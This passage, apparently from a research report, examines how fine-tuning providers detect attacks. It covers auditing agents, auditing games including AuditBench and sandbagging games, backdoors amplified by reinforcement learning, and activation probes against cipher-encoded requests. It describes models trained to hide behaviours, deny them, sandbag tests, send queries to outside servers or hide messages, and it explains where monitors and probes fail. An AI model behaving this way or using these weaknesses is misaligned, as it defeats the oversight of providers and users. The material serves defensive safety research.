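The agent can find a problem and still score the job below the threshold. In one audit of the model trained on insecure code without a trigger, the agent found serious security holes in the model's programs and an 11% rate of harmful replies on the benchmark. It described both accurately but gave the job an 8, which counts as a miss at a threshold of 9, even though a person who read the report would have known what was wrong.

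Detection also depends on which model acts as the auditor. When given rows of the training data and allowed to query the fine-tuned model, OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen 2.5 72B gave the harmless models suitably low scores but could not elicit harmful behaviour from the harmful ones.

### Why more tools did not always help

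Letting the agent query the model as well as read the rows lowered the AUROC from 0.849 to 0.788. Extra tools generally made the scores of harmful models higher and more consistent, but they also gave the agent more ways to find fault with harmless models. The agent did not always use the tools well. It sometimes ran Python only to pick random row numbers or write its thoughts as comments. *AuditBench* (2026), a later test of auditing agents, likewise found that they often fail to use evidence their tools find.

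The largest jump in the table probably has little to do with the tools. Detection at a 1% false-alarm rate rises from 4.2% to 56.2% with Python added, but the difference comes from a few high scores among the harmless audits. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two sets of tools detect almost equally well, and their AUROCs are equal.

When the agent had all the tools, one audit of a harmless fine-tune scored 9, so a provider that wanted no false alarms would have to raise the threshold from 9 to 10. Detection would then fall from 56.2% to 6.2%, because 80 of the 90 detections scored exactly 9.

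Without Python, the agent detected nothing at a false-alarm rate of zero, so some harmless audit must have scored at least as high as every harmful one. The 4.2% would then be an estimate between two thresholds, since 4.2% of 160 audits is 6.7, which is not a whole number. The 1.4% for model queries alone looks like another, because it is one fifth of the 6.9% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

Combining audits reduces the effect of a stray score from any one of them. Ten agents separately audit the fine-tuning job by reading rows of the training data and querying the model. An eleventh agent reads their conclusions, can look through their full transcripts, investigates further and gives the final score. Detection at zero false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the gain was smaller, from 40.4% to 55.8%. At about $1 each, the ten audits would cost roughly a twelfth as much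 as the average fine-tuning job, not counting the eleventh agent.

Repeating an audit helps less if the agent keeps missing the same attacks. Suppose a provider runs three audits and acts if any of them raises a flag. If each audit independently has a 56% chance of catching any given harmful model, three audits catch 91% of them. But if the agent always catches half of the models and catches the others 12% of the time, one audit still catches 56% on average, while three catch only 66%. Running more audits also makes it more likely that a harmless model is wrongly flagged.

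### Real weaknesses in harmless models

Some of the high scores for harmless models were justified. The model trained on Kashmiri text still refused dangerous requests in English, but it tried to answer them in Kashmiri. Its answers were mostly gibberish, and the agent gave the model a 4. The protein model answered questions about biological weapons that the original model refused, provided the questions looked like its training data. It also named diseases with unjustified confidence. It scored 6 in the audit that found these faults.

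In one audit of the Alpaca model, which belonged to a harmless customer, the agent wrote a harmful request in a simple code. The original model decoded the request and refused, but the fine-tuned model answered. Nothing in the Alpaca data had suggested using a code, so the agent had found its own way to break the model. In another audit, the agent gave the same model a score of 2 after finding harmful replies to 7.3% of the benchmark requests, compared with 5.3% for the original, a difference small enough to be chance.

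The experiment labels a job by whether its dataset was an attack, but the agent is told to judge how dangerous the fine-tuned model is. The agent can therefore be right that the protein model has become less safe, and the result still counts as a false alarm because nobody intended an attack. A provider might reasonably hold back such a model or ask for changes, but would be wrong to accuse the customer.

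One possible remedy is to count a weakness as evidence of an attack only if the agent found it by following a clue in the training file. This rule would clear the Alpaca model, because the agent thought of the code itself, but not the protein model, which misbehaved on prompts that imitated its training data. Egler and colleagues did not test such a rule, and they accept that a strong auditor can break a harmless model. Better auditors could therefore flag more honest customers unless providers also change the criteria for flagging.

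### How reliable the false-alarm rate is

If an agent raises one false alarm in 100 independent audits, the 95% confidence interval for its true false-alarm rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. Even zero false alarms would leave some doubt, because an agent with a true rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of raising none in 100 independent audits.

The 100 audits were not independent in the way that matters to a provider, because they covered only five models. Twenty audits of the Alpaca model reveal a lot about that model and little about the next customer's. If ρ is the correlation between two audits of the same model, the 100 audits carry about as much information as

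100 / (1 + 19ρ)

independent ones. Egler and colleagues do not report ρ, but their average scores differed between the harmless models, so it is probably above zero. The table shows how much this could matter if none of the 100 audits raised an alarm.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent independent audits | Highest false-alarm rate not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 | 27% |
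| 1 | 5 | 45% |

The threshold of 9 was chosen using the same scores it then sorts into harmful and harmless, and 56.2% is the best result from nine sets of tools. Both choices probably make the agent look better than it would on new jobs. But Kashmiri and protein data are harder than what most customers upload, so ordinary jobs might set off fewer alarms. The detection rate gives equal weight to only eight attacks, so replacing one that the agent always caught with one it never caught would lower the rate by 12.5 percentage points.

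A better test would need more harmless models, because repeating audits of the same five would add little. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would take 299 different harmless jobs, with none of them flagged. At $120 each, the fine-tuning alone would cost about $36,000, which a large provider could easily afford. Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most flagged jobs could be harmless if nearly all customers are honest.

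### Later auditors

Several groups have since tested parts of the approach. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an auditing agent work together to audit five models at Anthropic. The pair identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. However, the sabotaging models had not been trained to hide their behaviour, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

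Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, offer further evidence that reading the training data helps an auditor more than talking to the model. They trained models to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. An automated auditor that could only talk to the models could not reliably tell them from models without this training unless it knew which politician to ask about. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked out harmful conversations when it read the training data in samples of 100, although its precision (the share of flagged conversations that were harmful) fell as harmful ones became rarer. These conversations openly encouraged extreme acts, so they were easier to spot than the harmful data in most of Egler and colleagues' tasks.

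Newer models can also read data better. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.5 flagged every row of two attacks that Egler and colleagues had also used, but none of the rows in the paper's own dataset. Another approach for encoded data is to train models to describe what they have learned. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports that this approach identified the hidden behaviour at least once in seven of nine models trained on encoded data.

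None of these studies repeats the 2025 experiment with a stronger auditor and many more harmless jobs. Anthropic's list of its alignment research up to July 2026 doesn't include a direct follow-up either, but it also omits Egler and colleagues' own paper, so the lack of a follow-up on the list is weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### When to audit

All 13 models in the 2025 experiment were fine-tuned only on example responses, a method called supervised fine-tuning. Providers also offer reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) showed that later reinforcement learning can make a very rare hidden behaviour common, even if the data and scoring used in that stage are harmless.

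The experiments used Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Bad rows in the supervised stage taught the models to pass the user's question to an outside server, but after that stage they did so in at most 0.2% of replies. During reinforcement learning, the server gave correct answers, so replies that used it scored higher and the behaviour became more common. It reached 40% to 98% on questions like those in the training data, and 13% to 30% on other questions. When the planted behaviour was weaker, the same reinforcement learning did not bring it out, and a behaviour that does not raise the score should not grow.

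An audit before reinforcement learning could easily miss the behaviour. When it appears in 0.2% of responses, a benchmark of 330 requests has about a 48% chance of producing at least one example, and a set of 20 separate questions has a 4% chance. An audit early in the second stage might do no better. In one run with Qwen3-8B, the rate stayed at zero for about a quarter of the training, then approached 100% by the halfway point.

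Waiting until the end also gives the model time to send thousands of training questions to the server, and the server's replies can permanently change the model. In another experiment, the replies included recommendations for a brand of 3D printer. Qwen3-8B's mentions of that brand on new questions rose from 7% to 68%, and it recommended the brand even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the recommendations as advertising and refused to repeat them.

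Lai and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could spot the calls to the server, but only one of the 22 replies it flagged was a real case, a precision of 4.5%. This auditor had much less access than Egler and colleagues' agent. It was a Claude Haiku model with a prompt and no tools, and it was given a 1% sample of the reinforcement-learning transcripts, one question and reply at a time, so it could not look for patterns across replies. It also could not see the supervised training data or question either model. Lai and colleagues do not report how many real cases the sample contained, so the auditor's detection rate is unknown. The result is weak evidence of how a full auditing agent would have done.

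The result is still poor, because the auditor's prompt specifically asked about requests to outside addresses. Lai and colleagues nevertheless expect that a reviewer looking for unusual tool calls would probably catch these. A program that simply counted how often the model contacted each address might work better than either the auditor or the reviewer. The training tasks never mentioned any tools, so the counts would have shown the same address appearing more and more often.

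A provider that offers reinforcement learning therefore needs to monitor the model during that stage and audit it again afterwards. The later audit is harder in one respect, because clean reinforcement-learning data contains only questions and a way to score the answers, neither of which helps the agent decide what to test. Egler and colleagues' agent took its best ideas from the training rows. Unless the agent also has the earlier fine-tuning file, it has to rely on questioning the model to find the behaviour.

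## Auditing the model when the data gives no clues

A fine-tuning file that carries a trait in meaningless numbers gives an auditor hardly any clues about what to test, and an outside evaluator may never see the file. The auditor then has to work out from the model alone which prompts make it misbehave. Researchers use auditing games to measure how well people and AI agents can do this.

### The auditing game

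In an auditing game, a red team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and a blue team tries to find it without knowing what it is. The red team knows what it trained in, so it can check whether the blue team's report is correct.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate each reply. Reward models make systematic errors, and the red team trained a model to exploit those errors and hide that it was doing so. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found its hidden objective. Anthropic later released a copy based on Llama 3.3 70B, which it announced in *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*. (A model organism is a model that researchers give a flaw in order to study it.)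 Anthropic tried to expose the copy's objective through prompts alone and failed.

Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and there are too few experts for reliable statistics. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic therefore built AI agents to do the auditing. Their investigator agent could chat with the model, use tools that read its internals and search its training data. It won the Marks game in 13% of attempts, and one of its main faults was sticking to an early idea. When many copies worked in parallel and an outer agent combined their findings, they won 42% of attempts. The team had also used this game while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result. The data search and the tools for reading internals were both key to winning, so an auditor without the data would probably do worse.

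A second agent only had to write a test for a behaviour described to it, and in 88% of runs the test separated models with the behaviour from models without it. A third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten implanted behaviours, but a person had to read its many transcripts to identify the real problems. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but thinking of the right behaviour seems much harder than testing for it.

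### AuditBench

An auditor's performance in a game with one model is weak evidence of how they would do on others. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, has 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. A second set is based on the smaller Qwen 3 14B.

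Some of the behaviours can appear in almost any conversation. The model flatters the user, promotes itself, agrees with users who are wrong, encourages emotional attachment, becomes steadily peppier or defends the dignity of inanimate objects. Others depend on the subject. The model withholds information from users who might harm animals, invents references about AI safety, criticises specific AI laws, favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, fakes solutions to impossible programming problems or leaves loopholes in the scoring functions it writes for training other models. The last two have narrow triggers. In one, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. In the other, it hides messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data.

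Transcript distillation implants a behaviour by training the model on conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on invented reports that describe PRISM-4 behaving that way, and the model comes to act as they describe. A file of demonstrations is closer than a file of invented reports to what a fine-tuning customer would normally upload.

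Many of the models at first admitted to the behaviour when questioned. In a March 2026 summary of *AuditBench*, the confession rate was about 51% for document-trained models and 9% for transcript-trained ones. Sheshadri and colleagues collected confessions and had another model rewrite them without the admission. They then trained some models on the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning and others with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also makes the original confessions less likely. In the benchmark's first version, KTO reduced the confession rate to 1% or 2%. Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the KTO data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments.

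The investigating agent is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in most experiments it has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it has to reduce its findings to ten guesses. Another language model compares these with the true behaviour and counts the run as a success if any guess matches. The agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools, so every overall score comes from 896 runs.

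### Which tools helped

The three tools with the best results all take the model out of its usual role. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's reply and the model continues it. These tools helped when a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results, but not when the agent had to think of the inputs itself.

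| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with helper | 58.0% |
| User sampling with helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

User sampling can recover a trigger that the auditor would not think of. With chat alone, the agent rarely discovered the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. When the model wrote the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared the model's feedback to staff of different AI companies. In models with supervised anti-confession training, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs after document training and 14 of 16 after transcript training. The transcript result matters more to a provider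 because that training had rewarded only the assistant's replies, yet the model still produced users like those in its training transcripts.

Success depended heavily on how the red team had trained the model. On document-trained models, text completion with the helper succeeded in 86.6% of runs after supervised anti-confession training and 82.6% after KTO. Its overall score was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on transcript-trained models. Transcript-trained models with KTO were the hardest. No tool beat plain chat on them by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat. These models are also the most similar to what a customer would produce by demonstrating a behaviour and then training the model to deny it.

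Tools that read or alter the model's internals followed the same pattern. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with supervised anti-confession training, but lowered it by almost four points on both groups of KTO models. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that researchers can label, helped with a model that opposed AI regulation. The labels mentioned AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. It found the behaviour in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are models trained to describe activations in words, but in 15 by prefilling with the helper, without any access to internals.

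Other research supports caution about these tools. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a later finding that activation oracles and similar tools gave auditing agents no clear gains. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how easily researchers can read an implanted behaviour from a model's internals depends strongly on the training method. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours would also help with naturally occurring ones. This matters less to a fine-tuning provider, because a customer's hidden behaviour is also implanted.

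### Evidence that the agent wastes

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without having an agent investigate. They ran the tool on a fixed set of inputs, then either gave all the output to a language model, which made ten guesses at the behaviour, or checked whether at least a tenth of the outputs contained strong evidence of it. Some tools that did well on these tests failed to improve the agent's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

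The agent did not use plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the model's reply, it often started with words that the model would probably have used anyway.

A tool can also distract the agent. Petri's summaries helped the agent detect a model's deference to users, raising its success from 17 of 64 runs with chat alone to 41. But its success with the animal-welfare behaviour fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37. After reading the summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them, and in half of the runs it used those questions to check ideas from Petri. Honesty steering, which shifts the model's activations towards those of honest answers, was worse. The steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time on those.

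In other runs, the agent has the evidence but draws the wrong conclusion. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competition problems, but the agent asked general programming questions and never checked for faked solutions. Petri's summaries described the peppy model's growing enthusiasm quite directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

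A better agent might close much of this gap, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model. The helper's success suggests that the agent needed more persistent and varied questioning as well as new kinds of access. Researchers have since used the same models to test introspection adapters, which train a model to describe its own behaviour.

### False alarms in auditing games

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is told to find it. Most customers who submit fine-tuning jobs have hidden nothing, so a provider screening those jobs first has to decide whether a model is suspicious at all. AuditBench measures how often the agent identifies a known problem, but it cannot measure false alarms because it includes no harmless models. An agent could succeed in every run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones, and it would presumably make ten guesses about a harmless model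 too.

The scoring can also understate an agent's value for screening. An agent fails if it mistakes a model's growing pep for flattery, but that finding might still have led a provider to hold the model back for a closer look. AuditBench scores are therefore a poor guide to detection rates, which they could overstate or understate.

The game that Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues ran at Anthropic did include harmless models. The person and the auditing agent together made no mistakes, but the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent's transcripts contained evidence against the other two, and the agent almost always recognised the sabotage when it assessed conversations individually. That evidence got lost when the agent summarised about 2,100 conversations per audit, because even the harmless models behaved erratically in many of them.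 The person found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the average scores alone would have exposed all three sabotaging models if the harmless ones had behaved as well as Anthropic's released models.

### Models that hide their abilities

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its abilities during a test. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a blue team five models, two of which were sandbagging. The red team could also give the harmless models odd habits, so that treating anything unusual as suspicious would lead to false alarms. The blue team had the models' weights, their test transcripts and, for comparison, a small model it knew to be harmless, but it did not have the training data.

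In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. In the second, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. This table shows the team's estimates, after each phase, of the probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
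| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking tests | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have scored three by calling every model harmless, though it would then have missed both sandbaggers. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit for release. (The percentages are probably exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.)

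Reading transcripts failed because Cedar's mistakes looked like the genuine mistakes of a weaker model. The same method also raised suspicion about harmless models. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers thought Baobab's score of 49.9% might be deliberate because it was so close to half. Yew was a disguised copy of the small comparison model, but the team expected it to do better and mistook its poor performance for concealment.

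The team also tried to bring out hidden abilities with prompts, including worked examples, Bible verses and instructions to do badly. The team's one correct accusation was against Oak, which improved by 8 points on the hacking tests. But harmless models often improved as much, and Cedar improved less than Yew. Different models responded to different prompts, so the team could not use the comparison model to judge how much improvement was normal. Direct questions and attempts to make the models incriminate themselves did not help either.

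Probes, small classifiers run on a model's activations, came closest in the first phase. The team trained them to recognise deception, and they gave Cedar high scores on many tests. But they also responded to Baobab's double negatives, and the probe for Oak did not work. The team could not tell which scores to trust and mostly ignored them.

Training was the most effective method. The team trained each model on a single correct answer to a test question and measured how much its score improved, but did not have time to do this for Yew. Cedar improved greatly on several tests. Oak would have gained about 35 points on the hacking tests, but the team ran out of time before trying this. Harmless models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a hard science test, so the team kept suspecting it, and the comparison model gained 10 on a reasoning test. Training on a different kind of task exposed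 Cedar but not Oak, which hid its abilities in only one area. Training the models not to refuse requests mostly lowered their scores.

After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried more methods, now knowing which models were sandbagging. Adding random noise to the weights sometimes restored hidden abilities, but it also improved models that were not hiding any. Using sparse autoencoders, they found features related to errors and refusals in the sandbagging models. But the most active feature in the unmodified Llama model was also about refusing requests, so this method could have led to another false accusation.

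In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbaggers and accused none of the three harmless models, which had no distracting habits. A provider would face conditions more like those of the final game, because customers use fine-tuning to give models new habits.

The provider would have one advantage over the blue team, because it could compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which the rules stopped the blue team from doing. That comparison would have shown that Cedar did much worse on several tests than the model it came from. Lower scores would not prove that a model was hiding abilities, though, because fine-tuning can also destroy them. The red team's own harmless training lowered Baobab's and Maple's scores on the hacking tests by about ten points, and the team had to leave those results out of the game.

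### Testing a suspicion by training the model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training to look for hidden behaviours of many kinds. The auditor fine-tunes a copy of the model on open examples of a suspected behaviour, but updates only a small random share p of the trainable weights. If the model already has the behaviour in some hidden context, it should learn to show it everywhere with less training. The measure is

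R = score after training a share p of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

where the score is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts. If p is too small, no model learns anything, and if it is too large, every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues first tested five pairs of small models, with a hidden behaviour in one model of each pair. The researchers could not tell the two apart using ten kinds of prompting attack. When they trained 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen 3 14B, using examples that were merely related to the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had selected models that showed their behaviours clearly.

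It also worked on a behaviour that nobody had implanted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run, but only on hard-to-find prompts. With 5% of the adapter's weights in training, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model.

The natural comparison for this test is the original model, which the provider already has. But the provider must first suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with other kinds of audit under realistic conditions. The success with related examples also suggests that a harmless model with a similar habit might learn the behaviour quickly and be flagged wrongly. A provider with no clues would have to test for many possible behaviours, and each test would add to the chance of a false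 alarm. If each test independently flagged 1% of harmless models, 50 tests would flag about 40% of them at least once.

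## Probes that read the model's activations while it is in use

An auditor with no clues has to guess which prompts will bring out a hidden behaviour. Once the model is in use, the customer supplies those prompts, and the provider can check each one as it arrives. A text filter may miss an encoded request, but the fine-tuned model cannot give a relevant answer without decoding the request in its activations, which the provider can record.

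### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token. By the last token of a request, the model has processed the whole request, so many probes read only that token. Let h₁ to h_d be the activations there, at one chosen layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

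z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If p reaches a threshold τ, the provider treats the request as harmful. It can also set a second, lower threshold and send the cases in between to a reviewer.

To find the weights and the offset b, researchers collect activations from requests that they have labelled as harmful (y = 1) or harmless (y = 0), and minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

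The probe does not change the language model. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training gave the probe weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and an offset of −1. A request with activations of 2 and −1 would have z = 1.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) − 1 = 1.5, so p would be about 0.82. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the request, but a threshold of 0.9 would not. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) explains that z is proportional to the distance from a flat boundary between the two classes.

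Real models produce thousands of activations per token, but the probe adds very little computation because the model has to produce them anyway. By contrast, having an equally capable second model read every request could double the cost of the service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

### The CIFR benchmark

The main test of probes on encoded data is the CIFR benchmark, from *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. Youstra and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on each dataset. They chose a large model because smaller ones reasoned too poorly in encoded text.

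Seven of the copies learned to answer harmful questions in code, each using a different one. Five of the codes look like scrambled text, and two look like ordinary English. The researchers decoded the replies and graded them to confirm that they were harmful. The harmless copies learned general conversation, protein science, or how to imitate a stronger model's answers.

A probe trained on one fine-tuned model might learn quirks of that model, so Youstra and colleagues trained a single probe on activations from many models. These models covered four of the harmless datasets and four of the codes. The researchers tested the probe with new prompts on those models, and on models trained on three other harmless datasets and the three remaining codes. Two of the held-out codes were closely related to codes in the training set. The third was meant to represent a new family, although it works on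 much the same principle as some of the training codes.

The probe read layer 32, but most of the middle layers gave similar results. Only layers near the start and end of the network did noticeably worse.

### How four monitors compared

Youstra and colleagues compared the probe with OpenAI's moderation filter and with two language models that judged the requests. One was a Claude Sonnet model from October 2024, which had no part in the fine-tuning. The other was the fine-tuned model itself, so this monitor is a simple form of self-report. The instructions to both language models included examples and a warning about encoded messages.

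The table shows the share of harmful encoded prompts that each monitor flagged.

| Code | Moderation filter | Separate frontier model | Fine-tuned model judging itself | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three scrambled codes in the probe's training | 0% | 100% | 99.7% to 99.9% | 100% |
| English-like code in the probe's training | 0% | 45.8% | 87.4% | 100% |
| Held-out scrambled code, known family | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 96.8% |
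| Held-out English-like code | 0.2% | 80.7% | 88.5% | 99.3% |
| Held-out scrambled code, "new" family | 0% | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

The probe's advantage over the language models came almost entirely from the codes that resemble English. On the two held-out scrambled codes, it did slightly worse than both language models. The frontier model in this comparison is two years old, and a current one might do better on the English-like codes.

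On the harmless fine-tunes, the probe's accuracy was 99.6% to 100%. The separate model scored 83.0% to 99.7% and the self-judging model 86.0% to 99.9%, and both did worst on LIMA, a set of general conversations. The moderation filter scored 65.9% to 99.8%. CIFR's design calls for testing these fine-tunes with both ordinary requests and harmful ones in plain language. The paper gives only one accuracy figure per dataset, so it is unclear whether the filter's errors were mostly ordinary requests it flagged or harmful ones it missed.

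### Harmful meaning or unfamiliar text

Every encoded prompt in CIFR was harmful, and each went to a model that had learned the code. The harmless prompts were all in plain text and went to other models. A probe could therefore score as well by recognising coded text, or a model that had learned a code, as by recognising harm. The probe's near-perfect accuracy on the protein datasets suggests that it was not simply reacting to unusual text, but this does not rule out the other explanations. The language models' scores have a similar problem, because their instructions treated encoding as a warning sign.

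When Youstra and colleagues trained the probe only on plain text, it did poorly on new codes. Adding one family of codes to the training data improved it greatly, and each further family helped a little more. They infer that the probe learned a representation of harm that does not depend on the code, but a probe that was learning to spot codes would improve in the same way.

A better test would use harmful and harmless requests in the same code. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test, with probes trained only on plain text. Their AUROC was 0.97 to 0.99 on models that had learned the code and 0.27 to 0.46 on the original models. Attempts to train the models to evade the probes did little to reduce detection. These results support the idea that a model's activations reveal the harmful meaning once the model can read the code. They also suggest that a provider may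 not need examples of every code in advance.

### A hundred directions

A linear probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. After training their probe, Youstra and colleagues removed its direction from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so probes identified harmful prompts almost perfectly, and later probes were better than guessing until about the 300th.

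This could help with defence, because a provider could run several probes that rely on different directions. If a model's activations stopped showing harm along one direction, the other probes might still detect it. Youstra and colleagues also conclude that any single probe may miss harm that appears along directions it does not use.

The finding has the same weakness as the main result. Encoded harmful requests and plain harmless ones differ in many ways besides harm, and the models processing them were trained differently, so we would expect many directions to separate them.

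Youstra and colleagues tested whether the directions affect behaviour by adding multiples of them to the activations while the model answered. A strong enough push made the model answer a hacking question it normally refused, while its answers to a harmless security question hardly changed. But pushing the opposite way along the first direction also weakened the refusal. If the direction specifically represented harm, the two pushes should have had opposite effects. Strong pushes may instead disrupt refusals in general.

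### Keeping a probe accurate after fine-tuning

A provider may have thousands of fine-tuned models and cannot easily train a new probe for each one. Training one probe on the original model and using it on all of them would be simpler, but fine-tuning changes the activations the probe reads.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 138 harmless fine-tunes of eight open models in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable while Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. At the last token of the request, the original probes separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of at least 0.9987 in every fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning had made one of these models refuse less, so that it complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests, but its activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests.

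The probes' accuracy depended heavily on which token they read. After each request, a chat system adds a few fixed tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, and Cao and colleagues also put probes on the last of these. In the models whose refusals fine-tuning had weakened, these probes missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at their original threshold, compared with at most 3% for the probes on the request itself. The scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, most of all for requests that the model went on to answer.

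The near-perfect scores depended partly on the test data, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from sources not used to train the probes, those reading the request's last token had an AUROC of only 0.83 to 0.96, even in the original models. At the original threshold, these probes flagged 27% to 51% of the new harmful requests and 1% to 6% of harmless requests written to look harmful. Probes reading the start of the answer flagged 97% to 99% of the harmful requests, but also 47% to 83% of the harmless ones. A provider would have to set new thresholds, or choose between missing many harmful requests and blocking many harmless ones.

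Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found a less reassuring result with two smaller models and probes for four properties. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, but in only about 2% after quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large falls in 57% of all the updates tested, compared with 36% for probes of harmful requests. Duan read the final token of the formatted prompt, close to where Cao and colleagues found the drift. This may explain part of the difference.

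Duan repaired the damaged probes by running the same unlabelled prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, then fitting a transformation that aligned the two sets of activations. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, where success meant recovering at least half the lost AUROC or bringing it above 0.70. But a probe with a good AUROC can still use the wrong threshold.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probe and threshold to an updated version of the model. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 comparisons.

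This can happen because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of these prompts is then 2.33 standard deviations above their average score. If an update raises the scores of all prompts, harmful and harmless, by 1.3 standard deviations, the order and the AUROC stay the same, but about 15% of harmless prompts now score above the threshold.

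Lining up the activations did not reliably correct the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two versions on 27 cases each, and the rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one version and in 13 with the other. It worked better to run a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold from their scores. With 1,000 stored prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the new threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score.

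A provider could do this automatically for every fine-tuning job, but it must restrict access to the stored prompts. In Shire and Kim's tests, adding a few harmful prompts to the set raised the new threshold so high that the probe missed nearly all harmful requests. The stored prompts should also resemble the customer's traffic. A threshold set on English conversation may produce many more false alarms when the customer sends protein sequences.

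### Probes in large services

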